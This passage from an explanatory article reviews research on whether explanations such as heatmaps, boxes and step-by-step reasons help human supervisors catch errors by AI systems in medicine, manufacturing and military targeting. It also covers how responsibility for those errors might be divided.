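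The system did give a positive verdict on the lorry, which the operator could have questioned, but perhaps not in the time available. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US campaign group, argues in a 2026 report that short decision times and automation bias turn military supervision into rubber-stamping. It describes opacity and fragility as design problems that arise long before an operator sees the screen. For example, a model trained on aerial images of Houston may perform badly over Germany or Russia but still label objects with confidence, so the operator sees no sign of the problem.

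ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, with exceptions for urgent defence. That would prevent the most rushed decisions, but the chocolate inspectors had just as long and still missed many faults when the box was in the wrong place. ARI's other proposal addresses the cause of errors more directly. The supplier would have to document its tests, training data, known failures and appropriate uses before the military signs a contract. An operator could then learn before a mission, for example, that the software confuses lorries with launchers.

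In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025), Lauren Kahn, who also worked on the aircraft identification experiments, agrees that putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. But she rejects the idea that automation removes human responsibility. For example, under the F/A-18 fighter's manual, pilots must keep their hands off the controls during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier because the computer flies more safely, yet they remain responsible. She expects armed forces to write rules for accidents with autonomous systems, just as they have for ships that run aground.

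The catapult example supports dividing responsibility more than blaming the operator. If the computer failed during the launch, it would be unfair to punish a pilot for obeying the manual. The people who tested the computer and wrote the manual would have to justify that instruction. The pilot would answer for what he or she still controlled, such as monitoring the launch.

The same division of responsibility would work for the three errors. The supplier would answer for the accuracy it claimed and any known failures it concealed. The hospital, factory or armed force would answer for testing the system under local conditions and for the time and training it gave supervisors. The supervisor would answer for neglecting a check they had the means and time to make. Existing law only partly follows this division, and a court or military inquiry can apply the division only if the records show what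 each party knew.

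## What the studies have in common and where they differ

A supervisor who misses an error deserves less blame if the explanation could not have exposed it. The table compares the experiments with this in mind. Unless a cell names another measure, the figures are shares of correct decisions without and then with the explanation. A dash means there is no result to compare.

| Study and domain | Users | Explanation | Effect on trust | When the system was right | When the system was wrong |
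|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senoner and colleagues: circuit boards | 48 factory workers | Heatmap | Almost none | 93.5% → 98.6% | 86.4% → 96.9% |
| Senoner and colleagues: lung lesions | 113 radiologists | Heatmap | Almost none | 72.4% → 82.1% | 57.7% → 50.8%, may be chance |
| Müller and colleagues: chocolate moulds, harder task | 30 students | Box | – | Box on the fault: 67.3% → 98.1%. Box elsewhere: 70.7% → 45.9% | No significant change |
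| Jabbour and colleagues: respiratory failure | 457 clinicians | Heatmap | – | Standard model: 75.9% → 77.4%, may be chance | Biased model: 61.7% → 63.9%, may be chance |
| Prinster and colleagues: chest X-rays | 220 physicians | Box instead of a typical case | No clear difference in perceived usefulness | 85.3% → 92.8% | 26.1% → 23.6%, may be chance |
| Gaube and colleagues: chest X-rays | About 220 doctors | Marks on the image | Little or none | Better, but only for non-radiologists | Not tested |
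| Chanda and colleagues: melanoma | 116 clinicians, later 76 dermatologists | Named features marked on the image | Higher | Balanced accuracy for all verdicts: 79.9% → 82.7% | – |
| Spitzer and colleagues: CT and MRI scans | 47 radiologists | Step-by-step reasons instead of a bare diagnosis | Rated about equally helpful | 81.2–90.1% → 90.8–94.0% | Wrong advice followed: 25.0–30.6% → 30.4% |
| Matzen and colleagues: letters in place of satellite images | 245 online workers | Box instead of no software | – | Nearly all boxed targets accepted | Unmarked targets found: 74% → 52–67% |
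| Coram and colleagues: container seals | 237 members of the public | Spoken location | Slightly higher | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Kahn and colleagues: aircraft | 236 army cadets | None, only a statement that testing was complete | – | Answers switched, after right or wrong advice: 4.6% → 8.5% | – |

In most of these experiments, explanations helped people accept the AI's correct verdicts, but they seldom helped people catch wrong ones. Only the factory workers clearly got better at catching errors, and they had just five to catch. The chocolate experiments show that an explanation can undermine a correct verdict if it points to the wrong part of the image.

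Trust ratings were a poor indicator of whether decisions improved. They barely changed among the factory workers, whose decisions improved considerably, and rose slightly among users of the voice assistant, whose decisions did not.

Effect sizes are not comparable across rows, because some experiments compared an explanation with a score alone, and others with a different explanation or no software. Eleven rows are also too few to rule out that the pattern comes from the choice of experiments.

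### What 68 studies of heatmaps found

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps. The review includes none of the experiments in the table, partly because it excluded studies with simulated AI systems, so it is a separate test of the pattern.

In 47 of the studies, some participants worked without an explanation. Of these, 26 found a benefit from heatmaps, 33 found no effect and 14 found harm. The counts add up to more than 47 because a study could find a benefit in one condition and harm in another. Müller warns against reading much into the counts, since they do not reflect how large or consistent the effects were.

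The participants' task affected the results most. In more than half of the studies, people had to judge the AI system, for example by predicting its answer or working out whether it relied on a caption in the picture. Heatmaps often helped them discover such biases, but did not help them understand why a network confused two similar species of fox, because the maps for right and wrong answers looked almost the same.

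Supervisors have a different task: they must judge the image. Müller found no convincing evidence that heatmaps help with this, whether the images showed everyday objects or birds that only specialists can tell apart. Experts reading medical scans or sonar images of mines also usually did no better with heatmaps. Some studies reported a benefit, but they compared people who saw heatmaps with random guessing.

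Heatmaps were more useful for teaching. People who were shown heatmaps as feedback while learning to tell similar categories apart did better on a later test that had no heatmaps. A hospital or factory might therefore get more from heatmaps when training staff than on the job.

Whether heatmaps helped with the AI's right or wrong verdicts also depended on the task. They mostly helped with wrong verdicts when people were judging the AI, but only with right ones when people were judging the image. This may explain why Turek concluded from DARPA's programme that explanations help more when the AI is wrong, while most experiments with supervisors found the opposite. At least one DARPA project, the collapsed-lung study by Folke and colleagues, asked participants to predict the AI's verdict.

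Little evidence supports the second half of this contrast. Müller cites four studies of people learning to tell categories apart and one experiment with medical experts, in which heatmaps improved diagnosis when a disease was present but led doctors to diagnose disease in normal images. The abstract of the journal version, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), reports only that the AI's accuracy strongly affected the results.

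The review is also limited by the studies it covers. At least 62% used laypeople and only 9% used experts in the field. Barely half reported any statistical analysis, and Müller did not exclude weak studies. Müller also had to leave out experiments on finding a target, such as a tumour, because they compared a heatmap plus AI with no AI. Yet Müller expects heatmaps to help most when something is hard to find, based on decades of research on visual cues. The discouraging results for judging images therefore don't contradict the gain at Siemens, where workers had to find a small defect on a crowded board.

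In every study that combined a heatmap with information about what the network had detected in the highlighted area, such as a named concept or similar pictures, the combination worked better than the heatmap alone. This supports giving explanations in the profession's own terms.

### What clinicians say about their trust

*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) screened 778 articles and found only ten that measured how explanations affect practising clinicians' trust. Of the seven that concerned medical images, four found a positive association between explanations and trust, two found little or no effect, and one reached no clear conclusion.

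All four positive studies relied on what clinicians said about themselves. The largest surveyed 295 doctors in Taiwan, who were more inclined to trust and use AI if they found its results understandable. This is an association between two opinions, and doctors who already like AI may rate it highly on both. In another study, about 70% of pathologists and related professionals agreed that explanations had increased their trust, and about 10% disagreed. Rosenbacke and colleagues rated the risk of bias as at least moderate in all ten studies.

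The review's studies of numerical patient data come closer to measuring behaviour. In one, 41 doctors and pharmacists were more inclined to accept chemotherapy advice when it came with an explanation, but the explanations did not help them identify wrong advice. An earlier study by the same team found that clinicians often skipped explanations because they seemed redundant, complicated or slow to read, and that others looked at them only to confirm what they already thought. Explanations can't help either group catch errors, but they may still make both more comfortable with the system.

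### Why trust, reliance and accuracy disagree

Even different measures of the same heatmaps can disagree. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) divided 166 people into three groups. The first saw heatmaps from Grad-CAM. The second saw heatmaps from LIME, which alters parts of the image and measures how the output changes. The third saw heatmaps from Guided Backpropagation, which traces only positive influences back through the network and produces something like a drawing of an object's edges.

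The researchers measured trust and satisfaction with questionnaires, and tested understanding by asking people to judge the classifier's accuracy. They also calculated mathematical scores for properties such as faithfulness and for how little a map changes when the image changes slightly. People trusted all three kinds of map about equally. Grad-CAM gave them the best understanding, but Guided Backpropagation had the best mathematical scores. Some scores were related to people's understanding, though often in a counterintuitive way.

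These results are compatible because each measure leaves something out. A questionnaire doesn't test whether participants understood anything. A mathematical score is calculated from the map and the network without involving a reader, so it can miss that a faithful map is too intricate to use. The test of understanding checks readers' answers against correct ones, but those answers concern the classifier as a whole rather than any single decision.

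Reliance can differ from trust because people don't always act on their attitudes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* points out that someone may have to rely on a system they distrust. Someone else may trust a system mainly because it agrees with them, so its advice has not changed their decisions.

Supervisors who rely on the AI equally often can also differ in accuracy, as with the two supervisors who each followed 90 of 100 verdicts, though one made 100 correct decisions and the other 80. Researchers need both the supervisor's first answer and the correct answer to tell whether advice corrected or spoiled a decision. Twenty of the 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* asked for a first answer before showing the advice.

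The results of the 22 studies that measure appropriate reliance directly are no more consistent than those in Müller's review of heatmaps. Seven reported that their intervention improved appropriate reliance, five that the intervention made it worse, and six that there was no clear effect. Some of the interventions were not explanations, and 20 of the studies used novices, so the counts are weak evidence of how a radiologist would respond to a heatmap.

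### When checking is cheaper than redoing

*In Search of Verifiability* (Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, 2024) argues, in Müller's summary, that explanations help only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023) adds that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. Many will therefore accept the AI's answer unless the explanation makes checking it easier than doing the task themselves.

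A circuit-board defect meets this condition because the heatmap narrows the comparison with the reference picture to a single spot, and a quick check of that spot is almost enough to tell whether the defect is real.

A heatmap saves the radiologist from searching for a faint lung lesion, but deciding what the shadow is remains as hard as before. This fits the finding by Gaube and colleagues that marks on the image helped emergency doctors and internists but not radiologists.

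If an AI finds no cooling tower in a satellite image, a supervisor can confirm this only by searching the whole image, which takes as much work as redoing the analysis.

Weighing effort against benefit also explains why people in the Sandia letter task accepted more false alarms when the boxes were 95% accurate than when they were 50% accurate. Checking a boxed letter was equally easy in both cases, but it was less worthwhile with the more accurate boxes because it rarely revealed an error.

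This account does not fit the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues. Step-by-step reasons take a lot of work to check, yet they gave radiologists the largest gain over working alone. The radiologists probably did not gain by checking the reasons, since faulty reasoning did not lead them to reject a correct diagnosis. A detailed argument may simply be more persuasive, which helps as long as the model is usually right.

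In the chocolate experiments, the boxes were very easy to check but still led students to reject correct warnings. An explanation that is easy to check therefore helps only if the result of the check is relevant to whether the AI's verdict is correct.

### Radiologists who count the same evidence twice

As well as checking the system's opinion, supervisors face the difficulty of combining it with their own. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, latest version 12 August 2026) reports an experiment on this with 227 professional radiologists, which Pranav Rajpurkar described at the transplant symposium.

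The radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 patients at Stanford. They saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI gave a probability for each abnormality, without heatmaps or reasons. The radiologists estimated these probabilities themselves and said whether each finding needed treatment or follow-up. The researchers compared these answers with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, since most of the conditions have no definitive test.

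The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates 18% closer to the AI's, but did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. The AI had been trained on X-rays alone, so the history gave the radiologists information that the AI lacked.

The average conceals opposite effects. Predictions helped when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and did harm when it was uncertain. A perfect reasoner could never do worse on average with more information, so the radiologists must have been using the predictions wrongly. To find out how, Agarwal and colleagues fitted this equation:

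$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b\,E + d\,\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

$q$ is the radiologist's probability that the abnormality is present before seeing the AI's prediction, and $p$ is the probability afterwards. $E$ is the strength of the AI's evidence, the logarithm of how many times more likely its prediction is if the abnormality is present than if it is absent. A radiologist who weighs everything correctly has $b = d = 1$, provided that $E$ includes only what the AI adds to the evidence the radiologist has already seen.

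The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, with $b$ at 0.26 and $d$ at 0.88. They also mistakenly treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

An invented example shows how the mistakes interact. A radiologist notices a shadow and puts the chance of disease at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI's prediction is four times as likely with the disease as without it. If the AI has detected something the radiologist missed, the odds should rise to 1 to 1, or 50%. If it has only reacted to the same shadow, the chance should stay at 20%. A radiologist who always treats the prediction as new evidence but gives it a weight of 0.26, with $d$ set to 1 for simplicity, ends up at about 26% in both cases, which is far too low in the first and somewhat too high in the second.

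Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would therefore be a risky fix. If this radiologist gave the prediction full weight but still ignored the overlap, the estimate would be right in the first case. In the second, it would jump from 20% to 50% because of a shadow the radiologist had already considered.

The effort of checking can explain why the predictions did not help, since a probability alone gives a radiologist nothing to check. It cannot explain why uncertain predictions did harm, because radiologists who ignored them would have done no worse than before. A heatmap might reduce the double counting if it showed that the AI had reacted to a shadow the radiologist had already considered, but it might make the problem worse if the radiologist took the coloured patch as a second, independent opinion about that shadow. The experiment tested neither possibility.

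Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. In their calculation for one kind of abnormality, when missing a case has very serious consequences, radiologists should handle about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. The main results cover two broad groups of abnormalities and an AI system first described in 2019. Participants studied 50 examples of the system's output beforehand but had no long-term experience with it. Months of working with it might teach them when its predictions add something to their own judgment.

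### Calculating in advance whether an explanation can help

Experiments with professionals are expensive, so it would be useful to know beforehand whether an explanation has any chance of improving their decisions. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose a way to calculate this. Researchers first define the decision, including how much each kind of right or wrong choice counts. Using cases with known answers, they then make three comparisons:

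1. They calculate the best average score that an ideal decision-maker could achieve knowing only how common the condition is, and the best score with the full image as well. The difference is the most that anyone could gain from looking at the image, with or without an explanation.
2. They collect people's decisions without the explanation and calculate how much of that gain those decisions already capture. Only the remainder is left for an explanation to add.
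3. If enough remains, they run an experiment and compare the actual improvement with the possible one.

The method starts from the mathematical fact that an explanation calculated from the image and the verdict can't add information about the patient or product. An ideal reasoner with the image would gain nothing from the explanation. A heatmap can help only because people overlook or misjudge what the image shows.

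The calculation can be done roughly for the Siemens experiment if every correct decision counts equally. Calling all 200 boards sound would give 172 correct decisions. Workers who saw only the score averaged 186.6, so heatmaps could add at most 13.4. Workers with heatmaps averaged 197.1, which is 10.5 more. If workers had already averaged 199 without heatmaps, even a perfect explanation could have added only one correct decision.

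For the lung lesions, the same count would rank calling all 50 X-rays healthy (43 correct) above the decisions of radiologists with heatmaps (39.5 correct on average), even though a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary scan. If a false alarm counts as one penalty point and a missed lesion as ten, calling everything healthy gets 70 points, compared with about 21 for radiologists who saw only the score and 17 for those with heatmaps. Researchers therefore have to decide how serious each error is before they can judge whether an explanation is worthwhile.

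Guo and colleagues applied the method to deciding whether to perform a biopsy, using hospital records and chest X-rays. Making full use of the available information improved the ideal decision-maker's score by about a quarter. On their own, examples of similar cases carried more useful information than heatmaps from LIME and SHAP. But none of the explanations carried much information beyond what the doctors' decisions already reflected. The researchers had inferred those decisions from written radiology reports, so the study did not test how doctors would use the explanations.

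Guo and colleagues also reanalysed two earlier experiments with text. In one, people had to spot fake hotel reviews, and their unaided judgements captured little of the available information. Heatmaps improved their accuracy by 10 percentage points, but random highlighting improved it by seven. Much of the benefit may therefore not have come from what the heatmaps marked. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive. Guo and colleagues calculated that most of the explanations could add almost nothing to those judgements, and none had noticeably improved accuracy in the experiment. The method would have predicted this failure, but the researchers already knew the outcome, so it still needs to be tested on new experiments.

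The calculation is more useful for ruling out pointless experiments than for predicting successful ones. A large possible gain shows only that people leave information unused, and a particular heatmap may not help them use it.

Guo and colleagues also dispute the claim that an explanation must let people verify the AI's answer. Telling people how often a system generally errs doesn't let them verify its answer about a particular image, but it can prompt them to rely more on what they see for themselves.
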